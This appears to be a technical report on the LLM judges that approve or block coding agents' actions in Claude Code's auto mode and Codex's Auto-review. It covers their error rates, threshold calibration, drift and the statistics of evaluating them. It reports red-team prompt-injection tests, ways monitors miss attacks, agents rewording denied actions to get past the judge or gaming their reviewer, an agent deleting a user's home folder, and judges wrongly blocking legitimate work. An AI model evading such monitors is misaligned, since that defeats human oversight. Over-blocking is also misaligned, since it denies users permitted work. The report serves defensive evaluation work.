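Giving the judge more information can also improve its decisions in one area and worsen them in another. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks mainly by giving the judge more information about the environment, including whether a repository was public and the state of its git files. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

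Suppose there were 1,000 attacks and the old judge missed 12% of them, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks. The new judge would catch about 60 of the 120 attacks the old one missed, but miss about 18 of the 880 the old one caught, leaving 78 misses. This is a clear improvement overall. But if the new judge caught half of the old misses and missed about 2% of the old catches for every kind of attack, it would miss more attacks of any kind that the old judge missed less than about 3.8% of the time. For example, if the old judge missed only 1% of attempts to leak passwords, the new one would miss about 2.5%.

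Extra context might cause such losses by making the judge more lenient. For example, it may treat a push that contains a password as less serious once it is told that the repository is private. Anthropic tries to prevent this with a rule that a private repository is never a reason to let secrets in. Some of the 2% could also be random, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same action, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the old judge did so.

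The August 2026 post gives no FPR after the change. The new information could have lowered it by making the judge less likely to block pushes to trusted destinations, but the added rules on data handling could have raised it. Without a figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the extra security led to more wrongful blocks for users.

### Sending one type of action to a different reviewer

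A team can also leave a judge unchanged and stop using it for the actions it handles badly. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested this on a system that checks actions with fixed rules, a small classifier and a language model. The classifier was trained on examples of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a model with hidden instructions, but was never trained to judge agent actions.

With the classifier checking every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks, on file writes, deletions, emails and web requests. Its confidence score was 1.00 each time, so raising its threshold from 0.85 couldn't have helped. Fokou instead exempted seven types of action from the classifier and sent them to the language model, and wrongful blocks fell to 0 of 50.

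The exemption explains only 14 of the 18. The other four were shell commands, which follow the same path in both versions, and Fokou attributes those blocks to variation in the language model's answers. Successful attacks rose from 0 to 3 of 280. Two were exempt types, a file deletion and a web request. The third was the shell command `env`, which prints a session's settings and sometimes its passwords. Shell commands weren't exempt, so this miss probably also came from that variation. The exemption therefore seems to have removed 14 wrongful blocks and added two misses.

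Fokou designed both the system and the tests, and improved the rules after earlier runs revealed gaps, so the results on new attacks may be worse. The sample of legitimate actions is also small. A system that wrongly blocks nearly 6% of legitimate actions would still have a 5% chance of blocking none in a sample of 50.

An exemption like this can affect other areas because they share the same reviewer. In Fokou's system, the language model reviews at most 100 actions a day by default, partly to stop an attacker from running up costs. File writes and emails that no fixed rule settles now count toward that limit. Once the limit is reached, the system relies on its rules and classifiers for the rest of the day, even for actions unrelated to files or email.

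### What deployed products have recorded

There is little public evidence from deployed judges. Several Claude Code releases changed the treatment of a single kind of action, but mostly to make it stricter. Matins (2026), a digest of software releases, reports that in June 2026 auto mode began blocking commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, and `terraform destroy`, which deletes cloud infrastructure, unless the user had asked for them. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* describes a July release that added a rule against tampering with session records.

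Anthropic loosened one kind of check in Claude Code in November 2026. Mods, which are extensions the agent can write, now turn on in auto mode without prompting the user. A mod's tool calls also skip the permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one, though rules that deny an action still apply. This changed when Claude Code prompts the user, but it may not have changed the judge.

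None of these release notes gives error rates before and after the change, for the action concerned or any other. The Apollo test comes closest to measuring how a change in one area affects a deployed judge's decisions in others, but it used synthetic attacks and followed a change that made the judge stricter. There is good reason to expect that loosening a judge in one area will affect others, but there is no published measurement of how much this happens in practice.

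### Comparing verdicts before and after a fix

A team can measure how much a fix in one area changes its judge's decisions in others. It runs the old and new versions of the judge on the same labelled actions from every area, then compares their verdicts area by area.

An experiment in *Jev-Guard* shows why the verdicts from before an edit matter. The researchers edited five rules, including one that limited how long an organisation could keep analytics data, which they cut from 90 days to 30. For each rule, they wrote six cases whose right answer changed and six controls whose answer stayed the same. After the edits, the model's safe-or-unsafe output was right on all 30 changed cases but on only 24 of the 30 controls. The edit didn't cause the six errors, because the model had called those cases unsafe before it too. All six were requests to keep data for 14 days, which both versions of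 the rule allow.

Controls can also look fine because an edit had no effect. Another of the model's outputs, which chooses between "compliant" and "violation", was right on all 30 controls. But it was right both before and after the edit in only 21 of the 30 changed cases. It failed all six cases involving the data limit because it still called 90 days compliant after the limit had dropped to 30.

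An overall score can hide failures in the few cases a change is meant to affect. In the category test, the researchers split "credential access" into reading password files and reading access tokens. The model labelled 20 of the 24 actions correctly, but the four it got wrong were the only four that needed the new categories.

The team should count changed verdicts, or flips, in both directions, since gains and losses can cancel out in a total. Suppose it changes how its judge treats git, then runs both versions on 200 dangerous emails. The old version missed 30 and the new one misses 38. The new version misses nine emails that the old one blocked and blocks one that the old one missed.

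If these were results from two separate samples of emails, a rise from 30 to 38 could easily be chance, with a p-value of about 0.29. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the ten emails on which the versions disagree. If the change made no real difference to emails, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one is then

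2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.021.

When there are many flips, (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) is easier to calculate, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction. A result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The test works for any two judges that have seen the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the disagreements split 800 to 6 in auto mode's favour. The result is 794² / 806, or about 782, so chance can't explain the difference.

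This test needs counts as well as percentages, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks. If Apollo's unseen set had contained 100 attacks and the old judge had missed 12, the reported changes would be about six gains and two losses, with a p-value of 0.29. With 1,000 attacks, there would be about 60 gains and 18 losses, and the p-value would be far below 0.001.

In a small slice, a fix can do serious damage without producing a statistically significant result. Even if all the flips go in the same direction, the test needs at least six to reach a p-value below 0.05. The judge missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's set. A fix could add five misses with no gains, raising the miss rate from 17% to 27%, and the result would still not be significant. A team should therefore read every new miss in its most dangerous slices, whatever the p-value.

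Testing many slices causes the reverse problem. With 20 slices and a cut-off of 0.05, a team should expect about one false alarm even if the fix changed nothing. Dividing the cut-off by the number of slices gives 0.0025, which prevents most false alarms but would also exclude the email result above. A better response to such a result is to collect more dangerous emails and test again.

The old version's verdicts should come from a fresh run. Suppose a judge blocks certain borderline commands half the time, and the team adds each command to its test set when the judge blocks it. Rerunning the same judge would remove about half of those blocks. If the team compared a fixed version with the original verdicts instead, it would wrongly attribute that drop to the fix. Running the old version twice also shows how many verdicts flip when nothing has changed.

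### One company's test suite

Aziz's *AI Agent Guardrails* is a first-hand account of such testing at Lindy, whose AI assistant handles email and calendars. A second model, the validator, checks actions that reach other people. Its test suite has 60 cases, 33 it should block and 27 it should allow. For every change, Lindy runs each case with every combination of three prompt versions and three model sizes, for a total of 540 runs.

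Lindy's suite doesn't allow a single "false positive" for financial transactions and data leaks. For general actions, it requires 75% accuracy and a "false positive rate" of no more than 25%. Aziz appears to use "false positive" for an action that the validator wrongly approves, which is usually called a miss. If the term had its usual meaning here, an action wrongly blocked, a validator that approved every payment would meet the requirement for financial transactions.

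On this reading, the bar for dangerous actions doesn't limit wrongful blocks, so a validator that refused every payment would pass. The bar for general actions could also let a fix in one area change many decisions in another. If a fix for calendar invitations cut accuracy on emails from 95% to 76%, the new version would still pass. To notice the drop, Lindy would have to compare each case with its previous result.

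The 540 runs are also limited evidence, because each case runs only once with each of the nine combinations of prompt and model. If 2% of verdicts varied at random, about 11 of the 540 would change after an edit that had no effect. Even if all 33 block cases were dangerous, a validator that misses 8% of such actions would have about a 6% chance of catching every one.

Lindy adds a test case whenever a new kind of unwanted action turns up in production. Aziz doesn't mention doing the same for wrongful blocks. If Lindy doesn't, the suite will get better at detecting fixes that make the validator too lenient, but not ones that make it too strict.

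Lindy has also run into the problem of one change affecting other decisions when designing its validator's prompt. A newer version of the validator checks the quality of an action as well as whether the user authorised it. Lindy is still working on how to combine both checks in one prompt without the quality check weakening the safety check.

### Narrower fixes and their costs

Separate thresholds for each category would have prevented most of the damage in the invented example. They may also suit real judges, since the best threshold for Chen and colleagues' model varied widely between services. But each threshold needs its own calibration set. A conformal cap of 0.05% requires 1,999 harmless actions per set, so ten categories would need nearly 20,000.

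An action sorted into the wrong category also gets the wrong threshold. *Jev-Guard*'s model chose the right policy for only 40 of 50 cybersecurity cases, even before the extra level of grouping. Some actions belong in two categories. A git push that contains a password is both a git command and a possible leak, but Jev-Guard applies only one policy per request, so checking for both takes two requests. A team could use the strictest threshold that applies, but this would keep some of the wrongful blocks it wanted to remove.

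Adding to Claude Code's list of trusted infrastructure is a narrower fix, because it changes only how the judge treats actions that reach the listed destinations. Anthropic says that listing the organisation's source-control account and main services resolves the most common false positives. However, the trust applies to every kind of action that reaches a listed destination. If a team lists a storage bucket so that its agent can upload build logs, the judge may also become more likely to let the agent send customer data there, unless another rule restricts that data.

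Someone also has to write the list and keep it up to date. Claude Code can draft it from project files and the agent's recent commands, but the user has to accept or reject the draft as a whole. The saved list contains copies of the built-in entries instead of the `"$defaults"` entry, so it won't include later improvements to them.

A rule that no exception can override protects a dangerous area from fixes made elsewhere. Claude Code has a list of these called `hard_deny`, which includes a built-in rule against sending code or secrets outside the organisation. However, users can't clear a false positive under such a rule by confirming what they want. They have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode, which also removes the judge's checks on everything else. The rule can still fail if the judge doesn't recognise that an action falls under it.

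A rule in `permissions.deny` avoids that weakness because Claude Code applies it before the judge sees the action, so changing the judge's prompt can't affect it. But like other fixed rules, it applies regardless of what the user wants, and its patterns are easy to get around by accident. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring confirmation before `git push` doesn't catch the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`.

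Sandoval and Topcu's method, RCV, corrects the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. It uses the numbers that a classifier computes internally to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdict if that probability is above 50%. It uses one small statistical model, or probe, for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. In all 60 comparisons, two probes brought the verdicts closer to the intended policy than a single probe did.

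RCV has side effects. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on three moderation models and two sets of chat messages. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, and RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the models had missed. But the share of harmless items blocked fell in three combinations and rose in the other three. In the worst case, it rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, while overall agreement rose from 79% to 92%. That gain in agreement depends on the test set having many harmful items. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, RCV would lower agreement from about 98% to 91%.

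RCV also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses its judge through an API can't use the full method. A version that used only the model's confidence score caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the missed harmful items. The probes were also trained on labels from another language model, GPT-5 Nano, so they can learn its mistakes.

A team that only wants fewer wrongful blocks could use just the probe for "unsafe" verdicts. That probe can release a blocked item but can't add a block, so any item it releases by mistake would be something harmful getting through.

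## When does a tuned threshold stop being valid?

A judge's error rates can change even if its threshold stays the same. This can happen when a company moves the judge or the agent to a newer model, when users bring new tasks and tools, or when an agent proposes different actions after a denial.

### Exchangeability

A threshold that kept the FPR below 0.4% on last month's harmless actions is sure to do the same next month only if the new actions are like the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Two groups of actions are exchangeable if, once you shuffle them together, nothing about an action helps you guess which group it came from.

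Bista and colleagues give a bound for cases where the condition fails. If the threshold guaranteed an FPR of at most α on the old harmless traffic, the FPR on the new harmless traffic is at most α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any one event, such as the judge blocking an action, differs between the old and new harmless traffic.

When only the mix of action types changes, ε is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. In this invented example, users start sending more email through their agents, and the judge treats each type of action as before.

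| Type of action | Share of harmless actions before | Share now | FPR for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 80% | 70% | 0.25% |
| Web requests | 15% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Outgoing email | 5% | 15% | 2.8% |

Two shares have changed by ten percentage points each, so ε is 10% and the upper bound on the FPR is 10.4%. The actual FPR rises from 0.40% to about 0.66%. It would reach the bound only if the judge blocked nearly all of the extra email. The bound covers only harmless actions, so it doesn't limit how far the miss rate can rise.

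In Bista and colleagues' own tests, the FPR also stayed far below the worst case. They set BERT's threshold to cap the FPR at 1% on legitimate emails from one public collection. On legitimate emails from another, the same threshold gave an FPR of 2.1%. A simple text classifier could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so the distance between the collections is probably close to 1 and the bound would have allowed almost any FPR.

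The FPR overshoots its target by more when a team calibrates on curated examples and then runs the detector on real users' prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) in a model's internal state. The thresholds were set to target a 5% FPR on curated harmless prompts. On real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%, and one detector reached 11.6–27.2% across four models. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to another, though not perfectly.

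*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar problem with a monitor that reads an agent's internal state. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, a threshold chosen for a 10% FPR wrongly flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate that high would occur about 0.2% of the time.

### A new model behind the judge

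Suppose a judge scores harmless git pushes at about 60 and dangerous ones at about 90, with a cut-off of 80. A newer model might score the same pushes at 85 and 97. It would still rank the dangerous ones higher, but the old cut-off would block both kinds. Raising the cut-off to 90 would separate them again.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, measured such a shift. They gave three open models the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model had to say whether an action should be allowed or blocked, and in the other, it had to choose its own next action. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, on the first form and applied it unchanged to the second. Because they tested probes rather than separate judges, the study illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects deployed judges.

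The table gives the probes' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It also gives their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe cases and their accuracy on unsafe cases.

| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 100% |
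| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.997 | 52.1% | 92.4% |

A probe that gave every case the same label would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The ranking was almost perfect, but nearly all the scores had moved to one side of the old threshold. Resetting the threshold took only 24 labelled states. The table shows the results on 96 others.

The ranking was less reliable in a harder test, where whole families of scenarios were new to the probe. The best AUROCs were 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756. An AUROC of 0.756 means that about a quarter of the pairs of one safe and one unsafe case are in the wrong order, and no threshold can correct that. A team that replaces its judge therefore has to check the ranking as well as the threshold. If the judge answers only yes or no, the team can see that the error rates have changed but can't easily tell whether the ranking or the threshold is responsible.

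Outsiders may not know which model is the judge. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, describes a code change of 16 April 2026 that replaced GPT-5.4 as Codex's judge with a model called `codex-auto-review`. The change used feature flags, which are switches that companies can often operate remotely. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, so the new name may at first have pointed to the same model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the name alone whether the published error rates still apply.

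The same uncertainty affects auto mode. Anthropic measured the 0.4% FPR and 17% FNR with a judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's August 2026 post gives newer results but doesn't name the judge's model.

### A new model behind the agent

Replacing the agent changes the actions that reach the judge, even if the judge stays the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) gives an example using DonkeyRail, a guardrail much simpler than an LLM judge. DonkeyRail tries to detect malicious instructions spreading from one email agent to the next by measuring how closely an agent's reply resembles the emails it has read. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies written by GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 written by GPT-6.1 Sol.

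The difference arose because Sol did its work better. Half of the tasks asked the agent to quote an email or reuse it as a template. Sol reproduced the full text in 93 of those 96 cases and Luna in 30, and DonkeyRail flagged all of these correct replies. Quotation should confuse a language-model judge less easily, but a more capable agent could also cause it to make errors, for example by writing longer commands or using tools in unfamiliar ways.

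A new agent can also make new mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports from July that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The agent tried to redefine `$HOME`, which points to the user's home folder, to create a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly in sessions without the sandbox or Auto-review, so it is weak evidence about the judge's miss rate. But a calibration set built from an earlier agent's mistakes might not include any similar cases.

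OpenAI has changed the judge's settings to suit the agent at least once. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex release on 5 August contained a single fix, "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models".

If the new agent differs only in making fewer dangerous proposals, a threshold set to cap the FPR remains valid, but one set by weighing missed dangerous actions against false alarms doesn't. Suppose a judge's scores are accurate probabilities when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the rate then falls to one in 5,000. An action scored at 1% now has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, because its odds have also fallen by a factor of five. With the old threshold, the judge will block many actions that the same weighing would now allow.

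### New tasks and tools

Xiao also tested whether a threshold tuned to a stricter false-positive limit would still meet that limit when the task changed. For each agent, he raised DonkeyRail's threshold until the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. He then switched to new request templates and new formats for the source emails, and the guardrail wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna and 69 of 192 from Sol.

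The higher threshold also sharply reduced the guardrail's recall. In 19 of Luna's 72 attack runs, its reply carried a planted instruction that the next two agents both followed. The default threshold caught 11 of these replies, and the higher one caught only one. No threshold would have worked well, because a harmful reply from Luna scored higher than a legitimate one only 64% of the time. In an earlier run where the calibration and test requests shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies.

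*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests language-model judges on agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as "allowed", "unrelated" to the task or "unsafe". One judge, DeAction running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached 84% accuracy on MisActBench, the benchmark DeAction's developers released with it, but reached only 58% on *OSGuard*, where it labelled 21% of the unsafe actions "unsafe".

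Much of that fall comes from the labels. MisActBench labels only whether an action is aligned with the task, while *OSGuard* has two labels for actions that a judge should block. The published precision, recall and F1 figures imply that DeAction labelled most of the unsafe actions "unrelated", which would still have blocked them. If both labels count as blocking, its accuracy was about 81%, close to the original 84%, and it would have let through roughly a fifth of the unsafe actions rather than four-fifths.

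Comparisons within *OSGuard* give better evidence of a real transfer problem. Some of its actions come from ordinary tasks, and others from tasks with the same instructions but extra hazards in the environment. For example, an agent asked to clear a user's YouTube history may find it alongside other browsing history that it should keep. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best judge overall, correctly labelled all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but only half of the 58 from modified tasks. A judge that allowed everything would have scored 100% on the ordinary tasks, where every action was harmless, and 53% on the modified ones.

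When the same judge checked an agent's actions in 45 modified tasks, the share of tasks with unsafe side effects fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. Newer models may do better, but a judge that performs well on routine work can still miss a hazard that the user's request doesn't mention.

Auto mode is now going through a much larger change of task. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three subscription plans. Anthropic says that the data in its August post are specifically for Claude Code and that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the post gives no error rates for the other apps.

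### An agent that reacts to denials

An agent's next action often depends on the judge's last decision, so the actions in a session aren't independent draws from a fixed source.

Retries alone can raise the FPR. Suppose a judge blocks four of 1,000 harmless actions, for an FPR of 0.4%. If the agent then rewords each blocked action twice and the judge blocks it both times, the judge has blocked 12 of 1,008 harmless actions, for an FPR of 1.2%. A calibration set from sessions without a judge wouldn't include these retries.

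*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in a monitor for industrial machinery. The monitor compares each batch of readings with the history it has accepted. It leaves rejected batches out of that history, which makes the next batch look more unusual. One false alarm can therefore lead to a series of false alarms.

Retries can also raise the miss rate, because an agent that learns what the judge objects to can change its wording and keep pursuing the same goal. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, but they don't report how often this happens. Auto mode's flat block rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers doesn't show whether retries have this effect, because the experimenters planted the dangerous commands instead of taking them from an agent that had just been denied.

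A team can partly allow for this by calibrating on complete sessions, including retries, in which a judge was running. Changing the threshold will change the agent's behaviour again, so the team still needs to check the error rates after deployment.

### What daily monitoring can't show

In production, OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the judge approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. OpenAI can collect these figures without labeling any actions, and a rise in false positives shows up in them quickly. If the judge in the earlier examples reviewed 100,000 actions a week, it would block about 483. Doubling its FPR would raise the number of blocks to about 880.

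Misses can rise without changing the number of blocks, the number of user overrides or the delay. Suppose a new agent raises the number of dangerous actions from 100 to 200 a week and the judge's recall falls from 83% to 41.5%. The judge still blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, but misses rise from 17 to 117. Sandoval and Topcu make this point about safety classifiers in general, because harmful items that get through count as ordinary approved traffic.

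Teams therefore need to audit a sample of approvals. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain at least one miss about 69% of the time, compared with 16% before the change. Weekly audits would probably reveal the problem within a few weeks. If misses had only doubled, from 17 to 34, the chance would be 29%, and it could take months to distinguish the change from luck.

A team can also rerun a fixed set of known dangerous actions every day. This would reveal that a supplier had replaced the judge's model without notice, but not that a new agent had begun to make different mistakes. OpenAI runs attack exercises with people and AI systems to look for misses that its tests don't yet cover.

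Some ways of detecting drift need no labels. The simplest is to compare the current mix of tools and commands with the mix in the calibration set, as in the email example. Sandoval and Topcu's RCV estimates from a classifier's internal state whether each verdict is wrong, and raises an alarm when the number of probable errors stays above its normal level. They tested it on chat messages by gradually raising new kinds of harmful content from none to 30% of traffic. It detected all ten kinds in every run. The median detection came when the new content made up 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 400 of the added messages would have arrived.

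That is far too late for a judge that sees one dangerous action in 1,000. The method can also miss a change that leaves the number of estimated errors the same. An alarm only indicates that labels should be collected, and RCV then uses those labels to update its probes. In a simulation with a limited labelling budget, the update restored performance to within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases.

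### The order of recalibration

Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version after any change to the model or its prompt, then collecting fresh harmless examples, scoring them and setting the threshold from those scores before deployment.

Freezing the judge comes before setting the threshold because a threshold fits only the scores it was set on. The frozen version includes the prompt, the information the judge receives and any averaging over several runs. Teams that rent a model may be unable to freeze it. Xiao notes that the two models in his experiment were available only under general names, without dated versions.

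The examples have to be fresh because a team will usually have tuned the prompt on its old ones. They also have to reflect current traffic, so a new agent requires new examples even if the judge hasn't changed. A sample of only the actions that the old judge allowed leaves out every harmless action it wrongly blocked, so a new judge with the same weaknesses would appear to have almost no false positives. One solution is to let the new judge score live actions for a while without deciding which are allowed, and to have people label a sample that includes actions the old judge blocked.

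*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that confirming a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, confirming a rate of at most 0.4% takes 748, all of which must score below the threshold. One of the paper's test sets had only 23 distinct kinds of harmless task, too few to confirm even a rate of at most 10%.

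Before deployment, the team also has to measure recall on dangerous actions, including any new kinds the latest agent has attempted. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a model that can meet the cap only by missing too much. For a judge without numeric scores, such as auto mode's, each rewording of the prompt creates a new version to freeze and test.

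## How far can published error rates be trusted?

Most people who use auto mode or Auto-review can't run such tests, so they depend on published error rates. Auto mode's published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%. Most of the figures for both products come from the companies that make them, but three research groups have tested auto mode independently. Ji and colleagues tested it on AmPermBench, their benchmark of ambiguous requests mentioned earlier. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auto mode would allow actions that a task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with Caper, their own system, which runs a command before judging it.

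| Judge | Publisher and date | Figure | Measured on | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic, by April 2026 | FPR 0.4% | 10,000 employee actions | Not explained |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, by April 2026 | FNR 17% | 52 real overeager actions | Employees' denials and later flags |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, by April 2026 | FNR 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous by design |
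| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | FNR 81.0%, FPR 19.8% | 142 dangerous and 111 harmless actions, judged or not | Claude Opus, with human checks |
| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | FNR 70.3%, FPR 31.9% | The 91 dangerous and 69 harmless actions that reached the judge | Claude Opus, with human checks |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, August 2026 | FNR 7% | Apollo's synthetic attacks, number not given | Dangerous by design |
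| Auto mode | Anthropic, August 2026 | FNR 11% | 1,053 planted commands | Dangerous by design |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, August 2026 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 720 attempts at 72 scenarios | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Sharma and colleagues, September 2026 | 30% of unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Calls generated from 97 harmless tasks | Fixed rules |
| Auto mode | Sharma and colleagues, September 2026 | 1.3–2.5% of legitimate calls refused | 316 calls | Fixed rules |
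| Auto mode with another model | Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Harm in 62.7% of dangerous tasks, 3.9% of safe tasks blocked | 102 of each | Known by design |
| Auto mode with another model | Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Harm in 14.8% of tasks | 682 tasks | Rules and a language model |
| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | 99.1% approved | Requests to leave the sandbox, number not given | Users' approvals |
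| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | 99.93% approved | All actions | None |
| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Recall 90.3% | Synthetic overeager actions, number not given | Dangerous by design |
| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Recall 99.3%, or 90.2% with more categories | Synthetic prompt injections, number not given | Dangerous by design |
| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Recall 96.1% | Whole sessions from MonitoringBench, number not given | Not explained |
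| Auto-review | Anthropic, August 2026 | 5.83% of attacks succeeded | 720 attempts at 72 scenarios | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published error rates for Auto-review since April, although it has changed the judge since then. Anthropic's August figures are newer but don't include a false positive rate.

### Margins of error

Anthropic gives its 17% FNR without a margin of error. The figure fits nine misses in 52 actions. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from that, assuming that the 52 actions are a random sample. One common formula, which Wu and colleagues use for their own results, is the Wilson interval. For *k* misses in *n* actions, with *p* = *k* / *n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

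(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted 100 dangerous actions, the judge might miss anywhere from nine to 30 of them. The formula accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for the sample including only actions that employees happened to notice.

Anthropic's larger sets give narrower intervals, about 0.3–0.5% for the FPR and 4.4–7.3% for the miss rate on synthetic attempts to send data out. The second interval applies only to the kinds of attempt that Anthropic generated. If many of the 1,000 attempts were variations on a few ideas, the interval is too narrow even for those kinds.

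The first stage's FNR of 6.6% can't come from a simple count of misses among 52 actions, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs or given some actions more weight, but it doesn't explain its method. Without knowing the method, an outsider can't calculate a proper confidence interval for the 6.6%.

Repeated attempts can also make a result look more certain than it is. Trajectory Labs tested auto mode with 72 scenarios in which the agent reads hidden malicious instructions, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the true success rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes is

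*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 720 independent attempts, this upper bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere between. Statisticians describe how much results within a group resemble each other with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* attempts per scenario and *N* attempts in total, the number of independent attempts they are worth is roughly

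*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%. Anthropic doesn't report the results by scenario, so nobody outside the company can estimate *ρ* for this test.

Sharma and colleagues give some reason to think that repeated tests add little information. When they reran auto mode on the same calls, at least 95% of its verdicts stayed the same. Using only a quarter of the tests for each task also barely changed their results. They therefore resampled whole tasks to calculate their confidence intervals, since one mistake about a task can affect every test built from it. Trajectory Labs' attempts may vary more, because the agent could react differently to the same attack each time.

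The same doubt applies to the Codex result, a success rate of 5.83% (42 of 720 attempts). If the attempts were independent, the interval would be about 4–8%. But all 42 successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, which would be a rate of 6.9% with an interval of about 3–15%.

### What the denominator includes

OpenAI's two approval rates for Codex describe the same judge. Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated actions, which are requests to leave the sandbox. Counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox as approved raises the rate to 99.93%. If a share *e* of all actions reaches the judge and the judge denies a share *d* of those, the approval rate over all actions is 1 − *ed*. The 99.1% approval rate makes *d* 0.9%, and *e* is 7.2% in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, which gives almost exactly the published 99.93%.

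The higher figure helps estimate how often Codex runs into a denial, but it is a poor measure of the judge. A judge that denied 10% of escalated actions, more than ten times as many, would still have an approval rate of 99.3% over all actions. A team could also raise that rate by loosening its sandbox, which would send fewer actions to the judge.

Neither approval rate gives an FPR directly. Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% on actions that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% is the FPR only if all of those actions were harmless. If 0.5% of them were dangerous and the judge denied 90% of those, half of the denials would be correct and the FPR would be about 0.45%.

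The gap between this 0.9% and auto mode's 0.4% also doesn't show that auto mode makes fewer wrongful blocks, because auto mode's judge checks many ordinary shell commands that Codex would run without review, and such commands are probably easier to approve. Anthropic describes its 10,000 actions only as tool calls made by employees. If half of them were file reads and other calls that skip the judge, the FPR on judged actions would be 0.8%.

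OpenAI's recall figures depend on which dangers the tests include. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but that figure covers only attacks that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. According to a footnote, recall falls to 90.2% when the test covers all categories of prompt injection, including destructive deletions and data tampering. The miss rate therefore rises from 0.7% to 9.8%.

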